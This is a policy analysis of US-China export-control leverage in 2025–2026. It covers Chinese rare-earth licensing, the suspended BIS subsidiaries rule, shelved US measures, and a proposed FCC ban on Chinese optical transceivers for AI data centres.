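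In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) required licences to export seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and magnets containing them. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, which made it harder to evade by shipping through a third country.

### What the April licences did to supply

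China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in May 2025, 74% less than a year earlier, including 46 tonnes to the United States, according to Chinese customs figures. Chinese officials had up to 45 working days to decide on each export application, and many buyers had kept only a few weeks of stock. CLEPA, which represents European car-parts makers, reported in early June that officials had approved about a quarter of the several hundred applications its industry had sent since April.

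Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets. Suzuki stopped making its Swift model in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines. Chip factories had no reported stoppages in those months, probably because they use small quantities of rare earths and often keep larger stocks of critical materials.

Prices rose sharply outside China. The price of dysprosium in Europe roughly tripled within a month, to about $850 a kilogram. Yttrium oxide rose from about $6 a kilogram in January to $270 in November, according to the price-reporting firm Argus. Germanium, which had been under export controls for longer, cost nearly five times as much in autumn 2025 as at the start of 2023.

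American and Chinese negotiators reached an understanding in London in June, and magnet exports recovered to 6,146 tonnes in August. The United States also reversed its H20 ban that summer. MOFCOM left the April rule in place but approved licences faster. It could slow approvals again at any time without announcing a new restriction. The applications also gave it detailed information about foreign companies' products and customers, another case of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

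Losing some minerals does much more harm than losing others. In November 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce US economic output by $3.4 billion. That is far more than the United States spends on the two metals, but only about 0.01% of the economy. The magnets gave China much more leverage because large factories stopped almost immediately without them.

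### The subsidiaries rule and China's reply

On 29 September 2025 BIS tried to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries that were not on the Entity List. Its new Affiliates Rule covered any company in which listed parties owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly, according to Baker McKenzie. Holdings counted together, so a firm came under the rule if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%. The rule also applied to companies on the Military End-User List and some that the US Treasury had sanctioned.

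The rule extended to about 20,000 Chinese firms, according to Caixin Global (2025). That is about 25 times as many as Dallas had counted on American lists. But the rule would not have covered a former subsidiary with new owners, such as Honor after Huawei sold it, because the firm would no longer have met the 50% test.

Ten days later, on 9 October, MOFCOM issued its broadest controls yet. They covered five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), along with equipment and know-how for processing rare earths, some lithium batteries and materials for battery electrodes. A ministry spokesperson blamed American restrictions introduced since the September trade talks in Madrid. MOFCOM probably prepared such detailed notices well before the BIS rule appeared, but the rule gave it a reason to publish them.

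The most far-reaching of these was *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which extended Chinese law to goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, sputtering targets and parts containing the magnets if Chinese rare earths on a control list made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. It would also need a licence, whatever the percentage, if a listed product used Chinese rare earths and the manufacturer had relied on particular rare-earth technologies. By comparison, the usual US threshold for applying American export law to a foreign product because of its American parts is 25%.

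The 0.1% threshold would probably have affected spare parts more than complete machines. On a lithography machine worth $200 million, 0.1% is $200,000, enough to buy 235 kilograms of dysprosium at the peak European price of $850 per kilogram. If the magnets were 5% dysprosium, the machine would need 4.7 tonnes of magnets to reach the threshold. A replacement motor worth $50,000 would reach it with about 60 grams of dysprosium, or 1.2 kilograms of magnets. Chipmakers need a steady flow of spare parts to keep their factories running.

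MOFCOM would have refused most applications to export for military use or to listed buyers, including subsidiaries at least 50% owned by those buyers. It would have decided case by case on exports for research on AI with potential military uses, and on materials for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment that produces either. These provisions would have given Chinese officials influence over the suppliers of TSMC, Samsung, SK hynix and Intel.

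Geopolitechs calls the chip thresholds almost identical to those BIS had used against China. The 14-nanometre limits match, but China set its memory limit at 256 layers, whereas BIS set its 2022 limit at 128. China copied the method more closely. Both governments claimed authority over products made abroad because their own country had supplied something needed to make them. MOFCOM defended its controls as an internationally common practice in a statement carried by SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*.

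China's rules on foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December, but the truce came first, so it is hard to judge how well China could have enforced them. MOFCOM planned to make suppliers pass a declaration of Chinese content to each buyer along the chain, and it could have cut off companies that broke the rules.

### Nexperia's cheap chips

A smaller dispute that autumn had a similar effect on factories. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents. Wingtech was already on the Entity List, so the new 50% rule would have covered Nexperia. The Dutch government moved to take control of Nexperia in September, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, according to Transport Topics' *US Pauses Crackdown on Blacklisted Chinese Firms*.

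Nexperia made many of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of its finished products through China for packaging. Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of shortages. Replacement chips existed, but carmakers have to test a new part before using it in a vehicle. As with rare earths, China controlled a step between foreign raw materials and foreign customers. Both governments began to back down after the truce, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

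### What the truce suspended

Trump responded to China's October controls by threatening an additional 100% tariff and new export controls on important software. He and Xi Jinping then met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce. They published no joint text, but Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that the two governments' accounts were generally consistent.

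| | Suspended or reduced | Stayed in force |
|---|---|---|
| China | The October 2025 controls; the December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; bans on certain US companies; retaliatory tariffs introduced since March 2025 | The April 2025 licences on seven rare earths; older mineral licences; the ban on dual-use exports to US military users |
| United States | The subsidiaries rule; higher reciprocal tariffs; measures against Chinese shipping; 10 percentage points of the fentanyl tariff | Controls on AI chips, HBM and chipmaking tools; existing Entity List designations |

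The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes much larger Chinese concessions. It says China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, and calls this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". A general licence can make trade much easier because a company can make repeated shipments without applying each time, but Chinese officials still decide who gets one and can revoke it.

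Later events do not support the White House's description. Global Rift reports that the April 2025 system of case-by-case licences was still operating in December 2026. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reported that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about Chinese restrictions on selling rare-earth processing equipment. Neither promise would have been necessary if the controls had effectively disappeared six months earlier.

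The American suspension was wider than a deal with China required. BIS suspended the whole subsidiaries rule, including for companies owned by listed firms from other countries, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). Majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Russian companies, for example, also benefited. The rule would return automatically when the suspension ended unless Washington acted to prevent it.

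### Which US measures has the truce held back?

The suspension of the subsidiaries rule is the clearest case of China's mineral controls changing American policy. Bloomberg Government's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) describes it as part of an agreement in which Beijing delayed its new rare-earth controls, and both governments announced the two suspensions together. Some American exporters also had reason to welcome the delay, because the rule would have forced them to overhaul how they checked customers, but BIS had accepted that burden a month earlier.

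The evidence on other measures is less direct. In December 2025 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people, reported that the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecoms companies and other targets. It also reported that the administration would avoid major new export controls. Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) summarises the report, which Reuters could not immediately confirm. Benzinga's *US Reportedly Pauses Salt-Typhoon Sanctions On China* (2025) links the decision to rare earths and to a wider policy of "stability" towards China.

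Reuters found more shelved measures in February 2026, according to The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*. They included a ban on China Telecom's American operations and restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centres. Officials had also paused action against TP-Link routers, the US internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile, and Chinese electric trucks and buses. All of these measures would have restricted what Chinese companies could sell or operate in the United States, and none was an export control.

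In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was holding back more than 100 Entity List additions that several US agencies had already approved. The organisations included DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, and at least 75 worked in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. One of Reuters' sources said other Chinese companies awaiting listing had supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland (Malay Mail, 2026).

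| Measure | Who reported the delay | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS subsidiaries rule | Both governments | Compliance costs for American exporters |
| Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security | Financial Times, from unnamed people | Protecting tariff cuts and farm sales in the same deal |
| Major new export controls | Financial Times, from unnamed people | The president's interest in selling more American technology |
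| Restrictions on Chinese telecoms companies | Reuters, from unnamed people | Delays at the Commerce Department before the truce |
| Limits on Chinese data-centre equipment | Reuters, from unnamed people | The same delays, and the need for equipment during a building boom |
| Ban on TP-Link routers | Reuters, from unnamed people | The company's offer to address security concerns |
| Ban on Chinese electric trucks and buses | Reuters, from unnamed people | Delays before the truce |
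| More than 100 Entity List additions | Reuters, from unnamed people | A wider slowdown, since BIS listed no organisations from other countries either |

Rare earths are unlikely to explain all of the delays at the Commerce Department. Two of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been slow to advance the domestic technology measures for much of 2025 because he wanted approval from the White House and the commerce secretary. But two sources also said that after the truce, department leaders told the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The truce may therefore have led the department to deliberately pause work that was already moving slowly.

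The timing of Entity List additions gives stronger evidence. BIS added 143 organisations in 2025, with 82 in March, 32 in September and 29 in October, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). It added none in the first half of 2026, under the same president and the same head of BIS. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, it would have made about seven rounds of additions in the eight months to 26 June 2026.

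A lack of staff or ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because a list had been approved but not published. Particle News reports that Kessler had tried since late 2025 to avoid publishing new Chinese listings. Malay Mail quotes Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, as concluding that trade policy was overshadowing a national security tool.

It is still unclear how much of the restraint came from fear of losing minerals. Trump also wanted China to buy soybeans and aircraft, and he enjoyed his summits with Xi, any of which would have been a reason to avoid provoking Beijing. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, puts more weight on rare earths. She told Reuters that China had leverage and was willing to use it, which "ties the president's hands". Her explanation is credible because American officials had seen from the car-plant stoppages of 2025 what a slowdown in licences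 could do.

The risk of retaliation therefore probably limited new US controls, mainly by delaying them or leading officials to choose less provocative ones. It did not rule them out, since the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and on 15 November BIS announced a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad (BIS 2026).

Shelving these measures can also make the United States more dependent on China. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned in the February Reuters report that the United States was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths while letting Beijing gain new leverage in data centres and telecoms. If American operators install more Chinese equipment during the truce, restricting it later will be more expensive.

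### The exchange of June 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, CXMT and other large Chinese companies to its 1260H list of companies it considers tied to China's military. The list mainly restricts their business with the Pentagon and its contractors. Unlike the Entity List, it does not stop CXMT from buying American chipmaking equipment.

On 22 June MOFCOM banned exports of Chinese dual-use goods to ten American companies, including MP Materials, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Strikes Back at U.S. Sanctions With New Export Ban* (2026). Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026) reports that China also excluded 46 American companies from its government procurement.

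China's response was limited in that it did not end the truce or stop supplying American industry as a whole, and the ten companies were mostly defence firms. Including MP Materials was more significant, because the company is central to American plans to refine rare earths and make magnets without China. The ban on dual-use goods could make it harder for the company to obtain Chinese materials or processing equipment. The ban came only a month after the White House announced that China would address American concerns about access to such equipment.

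Delaying a competing refinery would prolong China's control over rare earths, though the ban also gives American buyers another reason to look for other suppliers.

### The two deadlines in January 2027

Most of the truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 9 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The extension covers six notices, numbered 55 to 58, 61 and 62, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule to the same date in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

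MOFCOM also extended its suspension of two sets of company bans by two months. One prohibits dual-use exports to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The other bars 11 organisations from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). During the suspension, Chinese companies must still apply for permission to do business with the listed organisations.

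The suspension of China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States had a separate deadline, which MOFCOM extended on 24 November to 27 January 2027. The ban on exports to American military users remained in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

MOFCOM made that decision nine days after the new BIS rule, which might have given it a reason to let the ban return. Beijing was waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule, and Xi wanted stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). China's restraint is evidence that new American controls don't always lead to a mineral cut-off. But the extension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the original truce,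 so Beijing can reconsider soon.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, and Ng (2026) expects them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Without a further extension, China's controls on foreign-made goods will take effect on 11 January, according to Global Trade Alert's *China*. The US rule on subsidiaries would return at about the same time.

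### Refining outside China

New refineries have so far made little difference to China's share of rare-earth refining, which Global Rift still puts at more than 90%. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in spring 2025, becoming the first commercial producer of either outside China in many years. Its output is small compared with China's.

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. The guarantee protects the company if Chinese producers cut their prices, as they did when earlier competitors were driven out of the market. MP plans to raise its magnet capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, with a new factory due to start in 2028. The United States imported only about 7,000 tonnes of magnets directly from China in 2024, although it buys many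 more inside finished motors and electronics.

Dysprosium supply may limit magnet production more than factory capacity does. If MP's magnets contained 2% dysprosium on average, making 10,000 tonnes a year would require 200 tonnes of the metal. Companies can use less by adding dysprosium only near a magnet's surface or by designing motors that run cooler, but they would have to test the changes first.

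Gallium should be easier to replace than heavy rare earths. In October 2025 the United States and Australia agreed to support a gallium plant at an existing alumina refinery in Western Australia, with a planned output of 100 tonnes a year. That is about five times the gallium metal that American manufacturers use directly each year, although Japan and other buyers will want some of the output. An American buyer that lost its Chinese supply of heavy rare earths in January 2027 would still have to wait at least a year or two before new plants could replace much of it.

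## The proposed US ban on Chinese optical transceivers

In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese models of optical transceivers, the mostly Chinese-made modules that link a data centre's machines by fibre. The ban would restrict US purchases, whereas China's leverage over rare earths comes from its power to withhold supplies. Microsoft and other American companies lobbied against the ban, and by early December the FCC had not issued one.

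### How a transceiver works

A transceiver is roughly the size of a pack of chewing gum. It plugs into a server or a switch (the machine that directs traffic between servers). The electrical signal from the switch gets distorted as it crosses the circuit board, so a digital signal processor (DSP) in the module first cleans it up. A laser produces a steady beam, and a modulator varies its brightness to match the signal. At the far end of the fibre, a photodetector turns the light back into a weak electric current. An amplifier strengthens the current, and another DSP works out what the sender transmitted and corrects errors.

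Current modules use four levels of brightness, so each pulse of light carries two bits. One lane sends about 53 billion pulses a second, or 106 gigabits, of which 100 are data and most of the rest is for error correction. A module with eight lanes moves 800 gigabits of data a second and is called 800G. Each later generation doubles the speed, usually by making every lane faster.

| Generation | Usual design | Position in late 2026 |
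|---|---|---|
| 800G | 8 lanes of 100 gigabits a second | In wide use |
| 1.6T | 8 lanes of 200 gigabits a second | Early production |
| 3.2T | 8 lanes of 400 gigabits a second | Production expected in 2028 |

Silicon emits light very poorly, so the lasers are made of indium phosphide. Some modules use an electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), which combines the laser and the modulator on one indium phosphide chip. Others use silicon photonics, where a separate laser shines into modulators etched in silicon. Many modules also need an isolator, which lets light out but blocks reflections that would disturb the laser. Isolators usually contain a garnet crystal made with rare earths.

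Assembly is difficult because the light must enter a fibre core about nine thousandths of a millimetre wide. A machine aligns the laser, lenses and fibre and fixes them in place. The factory then tests the module at different temperatures, and cloud companies run their own tests before approving a new supplier.

Large AI clusters need huge numbers of these modules because copper cables reach only a few metres at such speeds. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 processors and three layers of switches, with enough capacity for every processor to send data at full speed at once. Each processor then needs one link at each layer, with a transceiver at both ends:

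100,000 × 3 × 2 = 600,000 transceivers

Operators can reduce the number of transceivers they need by using copper inside a rack, or by letting one fast module carry the traffic of two processors. *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, puts the number needed for a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 systems at nearly 18,500. With two layers of switches and neither of these savings, that would be enough for about 4,600 processors.

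### Who depends on whom

Chinese companies earned about 60% of the world's revenue from data-centre transceivers in 2025 and sold nearly two-thirds of the units, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). China's Zhongji Innolight was the largest, followed by the American company Coherent, with about 17% of revenue, and then Eoptolink, which is also Chinese. Lumentum, an American company, had about 6%, but it is much more important as a maker of lasers.

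Counterpoint Research puts Innolight's share at about 27% for all of 2025, while the market research firm Cignal AI puts it at 34%, or $2.6 billion out of $7.7 billion, for the first quarter of 2026. Timing probably explains most of the difference. Innolight was growing fast, and Cignal AI put its share at only 25% a year earlier, so a 2025 average of 27% is plausible. Counterpoint counts finished modules and Cignal AI counts optical components more broadly, but a broader market would normally make Innolight's share look smaller.

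No American module maker is close to Innolight's size. Cignal AI puts Eoptolink second with $1.1 billion in the same quarter, while the American firm Applied Optoelectronics had $81 million in revenue, about a thirtieth of Innolight's.

The Chinese companies also depend heavily on the United States. Innolight earned 87% of its 2024 revenue outside China and Eoptolink 78%, mostly in North America, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Counterpoint Research estimates that the leading Chinese module makers get more than 90% of their revenue from the fastest modules, 800G and 1.6T, from abroad. Chinese demand for these modules is lower because US chip controls have kept Chinese cloud companies to smaller clusters that can use slower links.

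They also buy their most advanced parts from American and Japanese companies.

| Part or step | Leading suppliers | Who could restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal processors | Broadcom, Marvell (US) | US |
| High-end lasers | Lumentum, Coherent (US), Mitsubishi Electric (Japan) | US and Japan |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo Electric (Japan), AXT (US, with factories in China) | Japan and China |
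| Rare earths for isolators | Chinese refiners | China |
| Assembly and testing | Innolight, Eoptolink (China), Coherent (US), Fabrinet (Thailand) | China, in large part |

One American equipment vendor disagreed about the lasers, telling Fierce Network that most of them "come through China" (*Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*). Both accounts can be right, because a laser made in the United States or Japan may go to a Chinese factory for packaging or assembly. China also makes many simpler lasers, but Cignal AI and Counterpoint agree that most lasers for the fastest modules come from elsewhere. Kwon (2026) similarly reports in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* that Chinese suppliers meet little of the demand for some high-end optical parts.

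The chokepoint China controls is therefore the ability to assemble and test enough good modules. China's position is less secure than ASML's in lithography, because other companies already know how to do the work and mainly lack the factories to do more of it.

### How much supply would be left

The three Chinese companies most exposed to a ban are Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine, which together have 51% of the market by Cignal AI's count. If they disappeared and everyone else raised output by 25%, the remaining supply would be:

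(1 − 0.51) × 1.25 = 0.61

Data centres would get about 61% of the modules they had expected. The calculation treats revenue shares as volume shares and assumes that no one has spare stock. It also assumes that the other companies can find enough lasers and signal processors for the extra 25%, on top of any growth they had already planned. They would have to roughly double their output to close the gap.

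The result depends on which companies the ban would cover. Removing all Chinese suppliers, which have 60% of revenue, would leave 50%. TrendForce estimates that Innolight, Eoptolink and a third exporter, Cambridge Industries Group, have 46% of manufacturing capacity, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. Removing only those three would leave about 68%.

Chinese modules would still be available outside the United States after a ban, so buyers there could use more of them and leave the non-Chinese ones to American data centres. If American sites needed 70% of the world's modules and could obtain the entire non-Chinese share of 61%, they would have about 87% of what they needed. That is a best case, since other customers have contracts and may prefer their existing suppliers. But American cloud companies also build data centres abroad, where they could install Chinese modules and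 send the non-Chinese ones to their American sites.

Replacing Chinese transceivers would probably take at least two years. Counterpoint Research does not expect Western companies to be able to replace Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months. Two equipment vendors told Fierce Network that setting up American manufacturing would take two to three years even if rushed, and that moving the whole supply chain could take five to ten. Those vendors buy transceivers and would suffer from a ban, so they have reason to stress the difficulty. The longer estimate also covers more than is necessary, because the United States could stop depending on China without making every part at home.

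Innolight's growth suggests that output can rise quickly under the right conditions. Cignal AI's figures imply that Innolight's quarterly revenue rose from a little under $1 billion to $2.6 billion in a year, although part of that came from selling faster, more expensive modules. Innolight already had trained workers and approved designs, which a newcomer would lack. Even Fabrinet, a large contract manufacturer in Thailand, has said that parts shortages are keeping its shipments below demand.

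Price is a smaller problem for the largest buyers. One vendor told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5% to 7% more for American-made equipment, while manufacturers think the real premium is closer to 25%. If transceivers make up 5% of a cluster's cost, paying 25% more for them raises the total by 1.25%. Broadband and mobile companies have less money to spend, and the same vendor warned that they could lose out if cloud companies bought up a limited supply.

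### How the FCC could block new models

The FCC can restrict imports because electronic devices generally need its authorisation before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. It refuses authorisation to anything on its Covered List, which names equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The FCC acknowledges in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that it cannot add to this list on its own initiative. Another authorised body, such as a national security agency, must first decide that the equipment poses such a risk. This gives companies a good reason to lobby the White House as well as the FCC.

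A listing usually applies only to future products. Companies can keep importing and selling models the FCC has already authorised, but any new model or variant needs a new authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Operators do not have to remove installed modules.

The difference between a new model and a variant matters a great deal for transceivers because manufacturers often change a component to cut costs or cope with a shortage. Cignal AI expects many revisions of 1.6T modules and another round of cheaper 800G designs. If each revision counts as new, a ban would gradually cut off current generations as well as future ones.

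On 22 July 2026 the FCC also closed a gap in its rules by refusing to authorise certain devices that contain "logic-bearing" parts from a company on the Covered List. Logic-bearing parts include those that use digital techniques and run at more than 9,000 pulses a second. Transceivers run several million times faster than that. In effect, if the FCC would reject a listed company's switch, it will also reject another company's switch that contains the listed company's digital parts.

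Press reports disagreed on whether this rule covers transceivers. BTW Media included them among the parts the rule could cover. In September, Kwon reported that the final rule left them out, and Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs as NPO, CPO battle*, also described them as having escaped. The reports probably differ because the rule covers a transceiver only if its maker is on the Covered List, and the FCC had not listed Innolight or Eoptolink. If it listed them, the July rule could immediately affect new switches with their optics built in.

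### The draft ban and the lobbying against it

Members of Congress worried about foreign optics before the AI building boom made them so important. In 2024, senators including John Cornyn and John Fetterman objected when the Commerce Department exempted plug-in optical modules from a buy-American requirement for broadband projects (Federal News Network, *NTIA's waiver for broadband expansion poses national security risks*). In October 2025, Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding Innolight and Eoptolink to the 1260H list, and the Pentagon added Innolight in June 2026.

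The administration had been more cautious in its trade policy. It exempted transceivers from its 2025 tariffs, according to Cignal AI. After the truce, it shelved wider restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment.

On 4 August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was working on a ban on new Chinese optical transceiver models and that officials hoped to bring it into force by the end of the year. Its unnamed sources also said the government could still change or abandon the plan (Schuman, 2026, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*). Politico separately confirmed the outline with three industry officials (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*). The threat prompted a $19.1 billion sell-off in Chinese optical companies (Li, 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*).

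American technology companies quickly objected. On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which lobbies for them, asked the FCC to leave transceivers off its list. Microsoft was among a handful of companies that met officials from the White House's science office and the National Security Council, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Microsoft had 35 American data centres under construction and another 134 planned.

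ITI's John Miller told Reuters that a ban could arguably halt data-centre construction, because companies that had already bought AI chips couldn't connect them. He is right that the scarcest part limits the whole cluster, but a complete halt is very unlikely, and long delays at some sites are a more realistic fear. A ban on new models would leave authorised 800G and 1.6T modules on sale, and even a sudden ban on everything the three main Chinese suppliers make would leave well over half the supply.

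The House Select Committee on China wanted the FCC to go ahead with the proposed ban, arguing that a company on the Pentagon's list should not be wiring American data centres. On 25 September, senators Cornyn, Fetterman, Dave McCormick and Ruben Gallego introduced a narrower bill to keep Innolight's and Eoptolink's transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out of sensitive government* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce and Defense secretaries add other companies.

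The bill would extend an existing limit on federal purchases of Chinese semiconductors to cover optical transceivers. It gives suppliers five years to prepare and permits waivers where the government cannot find enough alternatives, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *McCormick, Fetterman cosponsor bill to prevent Chinese-made optical transceivers from being used* (2026). It would probably do little to slow commercial AI construction, but it would give non-Chinese manufacturers a protected group of customers. Fetterman and McCormick also have a local interest in the bill because they represent Pennsylvania, where Coherent has its headquarters. McCormick said the bill would help the state's manufacturers.

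By October the administration was considering a compromise. Morgan Stanley told clients that a ban might apply only to modules that can carry 3.2 terabits a second, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were discussing this threshold. Manufacturers do not expect to mass-produce 3.2T modules until 2028, and they do not expect data-centre companies to install them widely until 2029. Non-Chinese suppliers would therefore have about two years to build factories, which is close to the time the vendors estimate they would need if they rushed.

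The threshold would also leave Chinese companies free to sell everything that American data centres use today, so the current dependence would last until operators moved to 3.2T. It could affect which products companies develop, too. Cignal AI notes that Innolight is taking part in a Google project for 2.4-terabit modules, which would be below the limit. Nvidia similarly designed its H20 AI chip to stay just below the American thresholds.

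In early December the FCC had not published a ban or publicly addressed the issue, and the 3.2T threshold was still only a reported option. The delay makes it harder for other companies to invest, because a contract manufacturer that builds a large factory for American buyers could lose its customers if Washington then keeps allowing cheaper Chinese modules.

### What Beijing could withhold

China's embassy in Washington responded to the August report by promising "all necessary measures" against any action that caused material harm to Chinese interests. *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026), in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, said that American firms could not replace the Chinese volume within 12 to 24 months. In November, Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026) warned that further restrictions could directly obstruct America's AI development. Both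 newspapers want to discourage a ban, but their claims about the extent of American dependence on Chinese transceivers mostly repeat the findings of Western researchers.

China could retaliate by stopping transceiver exports, which would immediately hurt American data centres. It would also cut Innolight off from its main customers. Cignal AI estimates that American cloud companies provide over 60% of Innolight's business, and those companies would then have a strong reason to fund factories outside China.

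Restricting materials would cost China less in lost sales. China refines about 70% of the world's indium, according to the US Geological Survey, and has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025. I-Connect007 reports a warning from TrendForce that tighter controls on indium phosphide wafers could widen a shortage. Cignal AI also identifies isolators as vulnerable to China's rare-earth controls.

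However, many of the lasers that Lumentum and Coherent make from indium phosphide go into Innolight's modules. If China cut off the American laser makers' supply of wafers, its own module makers would soon run short of lasers. China could try to favour companies that sell to Innolight when it grants licences, but it could not easily control where each finished laser goes.

Like China, the United States can do serious damage to the other country's companies, but only by damaging its own as well. Innolight and Eoptolink would struggle to replace the signal processors made by Broadcom and Marvell. Cignal AI understates this when it argues that Washington has little leverage if China withholds key components. BIS could cripple the best products of Innolight and Eoptolink by requiring a licence for processor sales to the two companies. But American data centres use most of those products, so the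 immediate victims would include Microsoft and Google.

### Could a transceiver spy or sabotage?

The official reason for the ban is that Beijing could use transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt data centres. The senators point out in their news release that advanced modules can contain reprogrammable firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. The FCC argued more broadly in July that a compromised component can hide malicious functions for years and that ordinary security software is not designed to find them.

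Cignal AI replies that there is no real security risk. Transceivers have no outside management connection, and the switch or server controls them. They cannot store or analyse the data, which passes through at very high speed. Cloud companies also often encrypt the link with a standard called MACsec. This normally happens before data reaches the module, so a malicious module would receive only encrypted traffic.

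The technical evidence is mixed. The FCC cites *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), in which Yang and colleagues built a processor with a tiny hidden circuit. A program with no special permissions could trigger the circuit and take control of the machine. The experiment shows that hardware sabotage is possible and hard to spot, but a transceiver, unlike a processor, does not run a computer's programs. The FCC also mentions a 2022 attack that wiped modems across Europe. The attackers reached those modems through a management network, a kind of connection that a transceiver lacks.

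Other evidence counts against Cignal AI's view. More than a decade ago, the American test-equipment company JDSU sold a transceiver that could copy selected data packets from a link and send the copies elsewhere on the network. That transceiver worked openly and at 1 gigabit a second, and doing the same secretly at 800 gigabits would be far harder. But the product shows that a module can do more than convert signals if its designer includes the right chip.

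Spying would also be difficult for Innolight because the chip that handles the data is usually American. The company would have to tamper with a Broadcom or Marvell processor or hide another chip in a small, hot module that customers can take apart. It has more control over the firmware that adjusts the laser and reports the temperature, but to install malware on the server, it would also need a flaw in the software that reads those reports.

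Sabotage is easier than spying, because the module only has to stop working. Its firmware could turn off the laser after a certain number of hours, with no outside connection. Encryption would not prevent this, because the firmware does not need to read the data. If thousands of modules failed together, an operator might have trouble finding replacements. Operators can reduce this danger by checking firmware before they install it and using different suppliers on parallel routes.

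Supporters of a ban have not publicly produced a Chinese transceiver that does any of this. Schuman reports that analysts consider the concern valid but hypothetical, and that consultants disagree about how seriously to take it. Keeping Chinese modules out of military and intelligence networks is reasonable, since those buyers need relatively few and can pay more. The threat of data theft is a weak reason to accept a large shortage of transceivers for commercial data centres.

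Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a better reason for a ban than security. Both vendors who spoke to Fierce Network suspected that the government's real aim was to remove a chokepoint. A sudden ban would be a poor way to do that, because it would cause the shortage that officials fear Beijing might cause. A limit that starts with 3.2T modules suits this aim much better than it suits security, since it would not address any security risk from 800G modules.

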